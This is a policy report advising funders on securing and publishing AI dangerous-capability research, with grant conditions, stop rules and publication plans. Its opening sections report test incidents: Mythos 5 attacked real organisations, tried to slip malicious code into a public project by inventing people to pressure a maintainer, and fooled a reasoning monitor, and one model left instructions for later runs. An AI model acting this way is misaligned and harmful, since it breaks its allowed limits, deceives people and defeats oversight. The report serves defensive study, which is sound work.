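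When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the incidents, the live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. This is encouraging, although the company already knew what it was looking for. A different monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to classify the claim as true.

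### The British test with an open connection

The Claude tests were connected to the internet by mistake, but AISI deliberately allowed internet access when it was comparing two simulated networks in July 2026. Seven models attacked the networks in a total of 122 runs. AISI let them download tools from the internet, as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

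Models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on somebody being alert.

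Several safeguards had failed or were missing. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and was too slow to revisit that judgement. Nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone, because this had not seemed necessary. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the model to conclude that it could not solve the exercise by permitted means. This probably made the misbehaviour worse but cannot fully explain it, since models also misbehaved in runs with the correct prompt.

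The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI's security team didn't notice it until 28 July, when general monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. A monitor designed for this test could have detected the behaviour up to three days earlier.

One model also left public messages with instructions for other models working on the same exercise, and models in later runs found and used them. A breach in one run therefore made later runs more dangerous, although testers usually treat repeated runs as separate events. A team that finds a breach should stop all the runs, not only the one where it happened.

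AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. It resumed most of its work about two months later, after tightening network controls, adding live monitoring and reassessing the design of its tests (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Staff now have to justify internet access each time.

### Meta, Google and a setup error in November

Meta and Google have also confirmed similar accidents, as reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (CNN, 2026) and *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Indian Express, 2026). Including OpenAI and Anthropic, four large developers had such accidents in one summer, and all four have more security staff than a typical grantee.

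AISI made another mistake in the autumn, apparently a harmless one, while testing whether OpenAI's newest models could break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted weaknesses. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI took five months to build the network with a security firm, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Even so, a setup error let the models start with more access than they should have had.

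The error mainly affects the measurement, because extra access makes a network easier to attack. It probably doesn't overturn the result. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. But AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, after reforming its procedures. If a well-staffed government institute can still set up a test wrongly after five months of preparation, a funder should not rely on a grantee to check its own work.

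### Eight conditions for a grant

The conditions below are original to this report. They draw on these accidents and on the biosecurity rules.

| Condition | Failure it prevents | Evidence the funder can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Someone outside the team checks the network boundary before testing starts and after every change | An open connection that nobody knows about, as in the Claude tests | A dated list of attempts to reach outside systems, all unsuccessful |
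| The agreement lists the tools, accounts and money the model may use | A model misuses something it received for another purpose, such as AISI's internet access | The account settings, with spending limits and expiry dates |
| The team keeps specially trained models in one place and deletes them by a set date | Somebody steals a copy, or finds one years later | A register of copies and of everyone who opened them, then a deletion record with two signatures |
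| The team vets everybody who can reach the model or the hazardous data | An employee or contractor steals the model or turns off a precaution | A list of names, with confirmation that each person passed the checks |
| The team logs the model's actions and network traffic where neither the model nor its operators can alter the record | A break-in goes unnoticed for months | A sample log from a harmless trial run |
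| Testing stops when a measurable trigger occurs | Staff debate how serious an event is while the model keeps going | The time the team took to shut everything down in a drill |
| One named person, with a deputy, takes urgent calls at the team and another at the funder | A warning sits in a shared inbox, or each organisation expects the other to act | A test call outside office hours |
| The funder pays in stages | The funder discovers a weakness after spending the money | A payment schedule tied to the evidence in this column |

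Few projects need all eight conditions in full. The team that asks public chatbots textbook questions needs little more than a duty to report. In the laboratory trial with 100 novices, the most important limits are on the people who use the unrestricted chatbot. Their accounts should work only during supervised sessions, and somebody should read any worrying conversation the same day. The full list is for projects that let a model act on its own with its safeguards off, or that train it to be more dangerous.

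### Checking the boundary and limiting the model

Anthropic now asks outside testers of its unreleased models to follow practices that a funder could copy into a grant. By default, the sandbox should connect only to the service that runs the model, and testers should confirm this before every evaluation. They should also have the model itself try to escape, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. They should make sure the exercise has a solution, because models look for other routes when a task is impossible. They should also tell the model which systems are off limits, phrased as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") rather than as a description of the environment that may turn out to be false.

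The agreement should also name the organisation responsible for the boundary. Anthropic and Irregular were both competent, but the connection stayed open because they misunderstood each other. A team may have a good reason to want internet access, such as testing whether a model can find and use public tools. It should then explain why downloading the tools beforehand would not be enough, and list the addresses the model may reach.

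OpenAI's models got out through a flaw that nobody knew about, which even a perfect boundary check would not have stopped. Projects therefore also need live monitoring, and it has to work quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run against Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so a weekly log review could come days too late. Tests should not run overnight unless someone is on duty to monitor them.

Spending limits help less than one might expect. That fastest run cost about $50 and the median run $168, so a limit low enough to prevent a serious attack would also prevent most useful tests. During the package incident, Mythos 5 tried and failed to get money for a service it needed, then found a free alternative. A limit is still worth setting because it is easy to do and ends a run that everybody has forgotten. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends short-lived passwords and access keys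 that staff can quickly revoke, which limits what a model can do with any it takes out of the test.

### Keeping and deleting a dangerous model

The safest arrangement is for the developer or a specialist computing provider to keep the trained model and give the grantee only remote access. The researchers then can't inspect the weights freely, and a developer that hosts the model gains some control over a study that may embarrass it. For a small nonprofit with an ordinary office network, the gain in security will usually outweigh these drawbacks.

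If the grantee has to hold the file, few people should have access to it, and only while they need it. Anthropic has reduced the number of staff and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain its weights, and its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default. A grantee could take both measures on one rented server. It could also encrypt the file and split the key between two people. Destroying the key when the project ends makes forgotten backups useless, as long as nobody has kept an unencrypted copy.

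The agreement has to set the deletion date, because a team will nearly always want to keep the model for one more experiment. Deleting it on the last day of the grant may be too early if the developer disputes the result and wants the test repeated. Ninety days after the final report would be reasonable, with extensions only if the funder agrees in writing.

Vetting is harder for a foundation than for a government, which can consult police and intelligence records. A foundation can still require the grantee to check references, identity and employment history, and to ask about outside interests. It should ask only for confirmation that the checks took place, since it doesn't need to store private information about the grantee's staff. Vetting misses people who become a danger later. Requiring two people to approve any copy of the model protects against them as well, and costs almost nothing.

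Logs are useful only if somebody acts on them. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms. A grantee should have to write down why it dismissed a warning, and someone outside the team should read a sample of those reasons. The logs also need protection, because a complete record of a successful attack is nearly a set of instructions for repeating it.

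### Writing a stop rule

"Stop if anything dangerous happens" is a poor rule, because the person applying it is usually tired, in the middle of an experiment and hoping that nothing is wrong. For the nonprofit in the previous section, which wants to train a model to attack computer networks, the agreement could say:

1. If the model tries to reach a system outside the test and the sandbox blocks it, that run ends and a member of staff looks at the log the same day.
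2. If the model reaches an outside system, or a copy of the model turns up anywhere except the registered server, the team stops all runs and calls the funder within an hour.
3. If the model solves more than 5 of the 20 hardest exercises, training pauses until the reviewers have met.
4. In the second and third cases, the team sends a written account within 24 hours. Anyone on the team may stop the work, but only the funder's named contact may let it restart.

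The third trigger applies even without an accident, because a much better score than expected means the model is more dangerous than the reviewers assumed when they approved the project. The number 5 is invented, and reviewers would choose the actual number by asking what score would have made them demand better security at the start.

The first rule is milder because models explore their surroundings all the time. If every blocked attempt shut down the project, staff would soon look for reasons to ignore the alarm.

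The agreement should also require the team to warn anyone affected outside the project within 24 hours, even if it does not yet understand what happened. Anthropic told the affected organisations on 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents. That was quick for a case involving three victims and an outside contractor, but an organisation whose passwords have leaked would want to know the same day.

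A grantee that expects to lose its funding if it reports an incident has a strong reason to stay silent. The penalties in the 2026 policy may encourage scientists to report, but could also make them reluctant to write down their doubts. A foundation can promise that prompt reporting will never in itself count against a grantee, and that hiding an incident will end the grant. It should also pay salaries during a halt. AISI's pause lasted about two months, and many nonprofits could not survive that long without income. For a nonprofit with salaries of $25,000 a month, a reserve of $50,000 would cover such a pause.

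### Paying in stages

The nonprofit asked for $500,000. The funder could divide it like this:

| Stage | Payment | What the team shows first |
|---|---|---|
| Build the test network and write the exercises | $130,000 | Signed agreement, vetted staff, named contacts |
| Remove the model's refusals and test it | $120,000 | An outside engineer's report on the boundary, and a successful shutdown drill |
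| Train the model to attack networks and test it again | $200,000 | Results that leave the developer's decision open, and a complete register of copies |
| Finish | $50,000 | The final report and the deletion record |

The first stage involves no dangerous model, so if the engineer finds an open connection, it only delays the work. If the results of the second stage are enough to decide whether the developer should publish the weights, the team skips the third and collects the last payment. It will then have received $300,000, the price of the safer version in the earlier example. The reviewers don't have to choose between the two versions before they know anything about the model.

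Payments should depend on precautions and finished work, never on a high score, because a team that earns more by finding danger will tend to find it. The last payment has to be large enough to motivate researchers to complete any required deletion, which is tedious and which they have little other reason to do once they have their results.

If the team expects only a few weeks' access to a new model, it should finish the first stage before that access begins. A small foundation will need to hire a security engineer for a few days to read the evidence, since its own staff can't be expected to spot a badly configured network from a report.

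### Where laboratory containment is a poor guide

AI testers have no agreed scale of containment levels, so until the field settles on a standard, the funder has to list each measure it wants. A biology funder can write "biosafety level 3" in a contract and, at least within one country, everybody knows roughly what it means. An AI grantee that promises a "secure sandbox" may mean a sealed machine in a locked room or a rented server with the default settings. Several organisations have begun to address this. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security institute, has published a matrix that relates outside testers' access to risk, and Anthropic and the Australian government have issued the guidance described above.

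A scale would also go out of date faster than the one in biology. A laboratory's air filters work as well against next year's influenza strain as against this year's, but a sandbox that holds one model may not hold its successor. GPT-5.6 Sol failed against Zero Energy every time, but Zero Energy held for much less time than AISI's chief executive had expected. Like approval of a trial's design, approval of the precautions should therefore lapse when the team moves to a much stronger model.

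Viruses don't search for a way out of a laboratory, so laboratory precautions mostly protect against mistakes and equipment failures, which happen more or less at random. But a model working on a task will search for weaknesses in its containment, and over thousands of runs it is likely to find one that the designers overlooked. A low accident rate with last year's models is weak evidence that the same precautions will contain this year's models.

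Inventories may be the least reliable precaution to borrow from biology labs. An inventory will show that a vial was stolen, but it may not show that someone took a little of a living culture and grew more. Copying a model file leaves the original in place, so an inventory can be completely accurate while an outsider has a copy. A deletion record likewise proves only that the team deleted the copies it knew about. The funder has to put more weight on who could open the file and what left the network than on counting copies.

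In other respects a computer test is easier to control than a laboratory experiment. The team can rehearse the whole experiment with a weak model first, record everything, and cut the power in seconds. In a laboratory, an infected worker may go home before feeling ill. AISI ended every run within an hour of its alert, but it could not retrieve what had already left its systems.

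## Deciding in advance what may be published or shared

A funder has the most influence over publication before it awards the grant, while the team still wants the money. Once the work is finished, the researchers want credit for it and can post it online without anyone's permission. The funder and the team should therefore agree before the award on what to publish, what to share only with certain people, and who will settle disputes.

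US officials had no advance agreement about publication when NIH paid for the two studies that made bird flu spread between ferrets. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, NIH did not know how sensitive the results were until the scientists submitted them to journals. HHS had no authority over the journals, and had already tried and failed once to discourage a journal from publishing a paper that raised security concerns.

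Reviewing projects earlier proved manageable. In 2012 NIH searched its research for projects that used the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. It found 785, judged 10 of them to be dual use research of concern, and agreed on precautions with the scientists on each of those 10.

### The ferret papers of 2011 and 2012

In 2011 Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin, which had built the hybrid virus, sent its paper to *Nature*, and Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*. NIH staff referred both to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert committee that advises the government. The board worried that the papers would let other people make a virus that spread through the air between mammals.

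On 20 December, NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) announced the board's non-binding advice that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would help someone repeat the experiments. The government also promised to find a secure way to give the full details to people with a legitimate need for them, such as scientists who monitor flu viruses in the wild.

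The plan depended on that promise. Fauci (2012), then head of NIAID, told the Senate in *Dual Use Research of Concern* that the authors and journals had agreed to consider the cuts only if the government set up such a system. Officials would have had to decide who qualified, who would store the papers, and what would happen to a scientist who passed them on. The World Health Organization (WHO) also thought countries might send fewer flu samples if the results were secret, because they provide samples under an international agreement that gives them part of the benefits from the research. HHS eventually decided that restricted sharing was not feasible for these two papers.

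While the papers were on hold, American and Dutch export controls on sensitive information also stopped the scientists from sharing them freely with foreign colleagues. WRVO (2012), a public radio station, reported that when the board met again, the international experts it had invited needed special licences to read the new drafts. They saw only paper copies, which they had to give back.

In February the WHO brought together flu and public health experts, who preferred publishing the full papers later to publishing cut versions sooner. Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports that Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, was disappointed. The authors presented more data at the meeting and then revised their papers.

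The board voted on the revised papers at its meeting of 29 and 30 March. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. The board also voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions, after some scientific clarifications.

The two sides disagreed about whether a reader could soon use Fouchier's paper to cause serious harm. The majority thought the mutations it described did not produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The minority thought the new virus seemed to spread this way and to be as dangerous as the original. They also disagreed about how much the paper would benefit surveillance, because the minority thought surveillance was too slow to catch such a virus in time.

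According to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance on publishing mutant*, the board changed its position after seeing revised papers and confidential new evidence, and Keim suspected that it would have voted against publication if the papers had come back in their original form. CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* reports that one member, Michael Osterholm, complained about how NIH had run the second review, and that NIH denied the charge. Both journals then published the papers.

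Every board member still wanted a way to share sensitive results with selected people and expected to need it soon. *Science*'s editors supported an international system for this. *Nature*'s editors said they would not in future consider cutting key details from a paper or limiting who could read it.

Without a working system for limited sharing, the government could only ask for the details to go to everyone or to almost nobody. A funder that wants to share details with a limited group has to find and pay for an organisation to manage access before the results exist.

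### What four AI projects held back

In 2021 a Swiss government laboratory for protection against chemical and biological weapons asked an American company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, to talk at a conference about the misuse of AI in drug discovery. The company's researchers took a model that normally designs drugs and had it design toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including known chemical warfare agents. The researchers did not make any of them or check whether anyone could.

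They published an article about it in 2022 that gave the result and outlined the approach. The journal's reviewers could see more details. Ekins, the company's chief executive, recalls in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that the authors censored the text themselves, the Swiss laboratory approved it, and the editor and reviewers then cut more. The journal accidentally released the article before telling the authors.

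The cuts kept the details private, but readers still learned that a small company had done this in an afternoon. News outlets around the world covered the story, and the White House and the FBI both got in touch. Ekins thinks publication made people take the problem more seriously, but he still asks whether it should have happened. He now recommends deciding, before starting such work, whether to do it and how to share the results.

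Most tests of hazardous knowledge were private, so outside researchers could not use them to develop safeguards. In 2024 a group that wanted to publish as much as it safely could released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. According to the Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, the questions test knowledge that is close to the hazardous kind or forms a part of it. The group had experts review the questions, left out those that seemed especially hazardous, and took legal advice on export controls. No one can withdraw a dataset once it is public, so the experts had to be right the first time, and there doesn't seem to be a published check on whether they were.

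SecureBio has been more cautious with its 2025 Virology Capabilities Test. The test covers fixing problems in difficult virology experiments, including practical knowledge that people can't easily find online. Expert virologists with internet access scored an average of 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Outsiders can usually study some example questions from tests of this kind. SecureBio decides what to release, and it publishes the scores on a dashboard that covers nine model developers and more than three years. According to its *2025 in Review*, it keeps several of its newer tests private.

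SecureBio reports that the best models now score higher than the experts. This weakens one reason for secrecy, because someone who can get past a model's safeguards may learn as much from the model as from the answer key. But SecureBio still has to keep the questions out of developers' training data.

Microsoft's study of protein design is the most carefully planned of the four. Companies that make DNA to order screen each order for potentially dangerous sequences. In late 2023, Microsoft's researchers found that AI tools could redesign proteins of concern so that the screening missed them. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how they then worked in secret with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers, developed fixes for the screening software, and waited to publish until the fixes were widely in use. The study came out in *Science* in October 2025.

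### Access in tiers

Microsoft sorted the sensitive data and code into several tiers by hazard level. Researchers who want access apply to IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit, and give their name, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Before receiving anything, successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of secrecy. Under the arrangement, IBBIS can release material once the risk has fallen, and another organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the arrangement permanently.

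This is close to what the NSABB had asked for in 2012. As far as Microsoft knows, no leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access before. Fewer countries had a claim on the material, which no doubt helped, and Microsoft could afford to pay for tiered access, which most grantees can't. At a National Academies workshop in 2025, Jaime Yassif of NTI said that academics and small start-ups did not have the money to run such systems and that governments should help. Her slides (National Academies, *Responsible Development & Dissemination of AIxBio Models*, 2025) also list the need for a way to check whether an unknown applicant is legitimate. Without one, a committee will tend to approve people from famous universities and turn away equally honest scientists from places it has never heard of.

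Deciding what belonged in each tier was difficult. James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience, which worked with Microsoft, told the same workshop that reviewers of an earlier report on the project had disagreed widely about the risk. The most cautious reviewers could have too much influence, because the authors kept removing information until everyone was satisfied. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) contrasts this with a review at EvolutionaryScale, a company that makes protein models. EvolutionaryScale asked its reviewers to focus on concrete, immediate risks, and they agreed fairly easily. They might have agreed because the model was less worrying, but a funder could easily give reviewers the same instruction. The funder should also decide beforehand how many reviewers have to object before the team removes something.

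It is too early to judge how well Microsoft's system works. There are no public figures on how many people have applied, how many IBBIS has refused, or how long applicants waited. Researchers have continued the work, however. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, tested redesigned versions of harmless proteins in a laboratory and found that current tools could not reliably rewrite a protein so that it still worked and escaped screening. The danger was therefore less immediate than the computer results alone suggested. But several members of this team, including Diggans, had worked on the original project, so the study does not show that an outsider could get the data.

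### The five things a project can release

An elicitation project can release five things: the finding, the score, the test items, the elicitation method and the trained model. Arguments about whether to publish "the research" often go badly because the right answer is seldom the same for all five.

The finding is the plain statement that a model can do something dangerous. Defenders need it to prepare, and policymakers need it to act. Even at its most cautious, in December 2011, the NSABB wanted the journals to publish the ferret studies' conclusions. The objection is that attackers also learn from the finding what is worth trying. A funder should normally let the team publish it, after a delay if somebody can fix the problem in the meantime.

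Publishing scores lets outsiders compare models, follow progress and check a developer's reassurances. But a detailed table of scores could show a criminal which model to use for each part of an attack, and a developer may try to raise its model's score. The team can publish the overall score and give the breakdown only to people working on defences. It should publish low scores too, since readers who see only the alarming results will overestimate what the models can do.

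Publishing the test items lets other scientists look for mistakes and repeat the test exactly. It also lets more people work on safeguards, which was the main reason for releasing WMDP. But the questions may end up in training data, and the answers may be hazardous. A few harmless examples show readers what sort of test it is, though not whether the rest of the questions are any good.

Other testers often want the elicitation method most, because without it they may test their own models too weakly, but an attacker could use the same method immediately. If the developer can block the method, the team can publish more after the developer has done so. If the model's weights are already public, the team should publish little beyond standard techniques that attackers already know.

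The trained model is the hardest output to justify releasing. Researchers could use it to test defences and check every claim in the paper, but attackers could download it too. The WMDP team suggested letting approved users, such as security professionals and virologists, query an unrestricted model through an interface without being able to download it. Funders should not allow grantees to offer more access than this.

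Releasing a version with the dangerous material removed still carries risk, because other people can sometimes restore the missing ability. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes an experiment in which further training on public data partly restored an ability that the developers of the biology model Evo 2 had tried to leave out. GovAI thinks such filtering slows attackers but doesn't stop them. When EvolutionaryScale left millions of virus sequences out of the data for one of its models, the model also became somewhat less useful to vaccine developers. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, who co-wrote a plan to restrict the most hazardous biological data, told Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that legitimate researchers should still have access.

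Scientists normally rely on replication to catch errors, and secrecy makes replication harder. A funder can partly solve this by paying a second team to repeat the test under the same secrecy rules and publish whether it got the same result. Readers would still have to trust the two teams instead of checking for themselves, but that is much better than trusting one, particularly when a company may change its plans because of the result.

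Sometimes a team will find nobody who could safely be given a result and would also act on it. Such a project has few benefits, and the funder should probably not pay for it. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison made a similar point at the workshop. He thinks science should be open unless there is a very specific need for control, and that researchers may not want to do the work at all if the harm is great enough.

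### Telling the developer first

Security researchers who find a flaw in software often tell its maker privately and allow time for a fix. Microsoft modelled its study on this practice. The same approach makes sense for most elicitation research, since the model's developer can often reduce the danger before anyone else hears of it.

The developer is not always the one who can fix the problem. In Microsoft's study, the DNA companies needed the warning because they could improve their screening, while the makers of the design tools could do much less. If a team finds that a model can break into a common type of network, it should tell the people who defend such networks as well as the model's developer. If the model discovered an unknown flaw in a particular program, the team should tell the program's maker first.

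Developers and researchers will sometimes disagree about what to publish. A developer may sincerely believe that an article reveals too much, or it may want to avoid bad publicity before a launch. Researchers may underestimate how useful their method would be to an attacker, or they may be rushing to publish before a rival does. An outsider cannot easily tell these reasons apart, so the agreement should deal separately with three kinds of disagreement.

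- If the developer thinks the result is wrong, it can send corrections, and the team can publish the developer's reply alongside the article.
- If the developer thinks a detail is dangerous, an independent person whom both sides accepted before the grant decides whether the team has to remove it.
- If the developer wants more time, it has to say what it is fixing and when it will finish. The same independent person can then allow one extension.

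The developer should never be able to suppress a study's findings permanently. The contract that gives the research team access to the developer's model may already allow this, so the funder should read it before awarding the grant and refuse to pay for the study if it does. Outside testers can get better terms. SecureBio, for example, tested one model before its release and published the scores.

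Suppose the nonprofit training a model to attack computer networks finds that the model is very good at it. The developer plans to publish the original model's weights in five weeks, and asks the nonprofit to say nothing for 60 days. If the nonprofit agrees, the public will hear about the danger more than three weeks after anybody can download the model. The waiting period should therefore end no later than the day of the release. The nonprofit should also be free to warn a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute immediately, because officials may be able to persuade the developer to delay the release.

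### What the 2026 policy requires of scientists and journals

The US policy of July 2026 includes some rules on information, mostly for borderline gain-of-function projects. The scientist and the institution's committee can include steps in their risk-reduction plan such as telling the journal about the work before submitting a paper. If a journal asks authors to identify this kind of research in their cover letters, scientists must describe their precautions, any limits on information that the funder imposed, and where the committee's review stands.

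The U.S. Government only suggests that journals consider setting up special procedures for these papers and that editors review them more strictly than usual. It also tells institutions to avoid publishing anything that would compromise national security or the safety of research. But its policy does not create a system for sharing sensitive results with selected scientists, fourteen years after the NSABB unanimously called for one.

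Stricter journals would make little difference to elicitation research, even if the policy covered it. Gitter pointed out that many developers of biological AI tools don't care about journals and post their models and results on their own websites, so a funder's agreement has to cover every way of making something public. NTI's *Bio Funders Compact* is broad enough, because the review it suggests covers any data the team makes public as well as its publications.

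### A model publication plan

For the nonprofit's project, the plan could begin with a table of who receives what:

| Output | Developer | Approved researchers and defenders | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Within two working days | As soon as they can use it to reduce the danger | After 60 days, or when the developer releases the model, if that is sooner |
| Score | Full results | Results for the tasks they defend against | Overall score, with the finding |
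| Test items | A sample, with a promise not to train on it | A custodian runs the test for them | Three harmless examples |
| Method of elicitation | Full description | Enough to test their own systems | General description only |
| Trained model | Supervised remote tests | Supervised remote tests by one replication team, before the deletion date | Never |

The numbers are only suggestions. The terms that go with the table could read:

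1. This plan covers papers, talks, blog posts, social media, code, data and model files.
2. The team will send the funder's reviewer anything it wants to make public 20 working days beforehand. The reviewer may ask for cuts only to prevent serious harm, and must explain them in writing. Embarrassment to the funder or the developer is not a reason.
3. If the reviewer does not answer in time, the team may publish the finding and the overall score when the table allows it. Everything else waits.
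4. The developer may correct mistakes, ask for cuts and ask for one extension of up to 30 days. It may not forbid the finding, and no extension lasts beyond the day it releases the model.
5. If the team, the funder and the developer can't agree, the independent person named in this plan will decide within ten working days.
6. If the team discovers something that the table does not cover, it will tell the reviewer and nobody else until they have agreed where it belongs. Urgent warnings to people in danger are an exception.
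7. A named custodian will keep the withheld test items and the description of the method, and decide who may use them. The funder will pay for this for five years. Once a year the custodian will check whether each item still needs to be secret.
8. The team may always say that it has withheld something, and give the reason in general terms.
9. These terms continue after the last payment. If the team breaks them, the funder may ask for its money back and refuse future grants.

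Term 6 is needed because nobody can predict every result. In 2001, scientists working on pest control accidentally found a way to make a mousepox vaccine fail, and others feared that a similar change to smallpox would defeat the human vaccine. A plan that covered only expected results would not have helped the scientists decide what to publish.

A lawyer should check the second term before anyone signs. The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2013 that US export controls exempted research that scientists would ordinarily publish freely, but that the research could lose this exemption if a government funder required a security review before publication. If the subject was on the export control list, a foreign member of the team might then need a licence to see the results, even in an American office. Some universities would not accept federal grants on such terms. A private foundation's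 review may have different legal effects, but the team needs to know what they are before it hires anyone.
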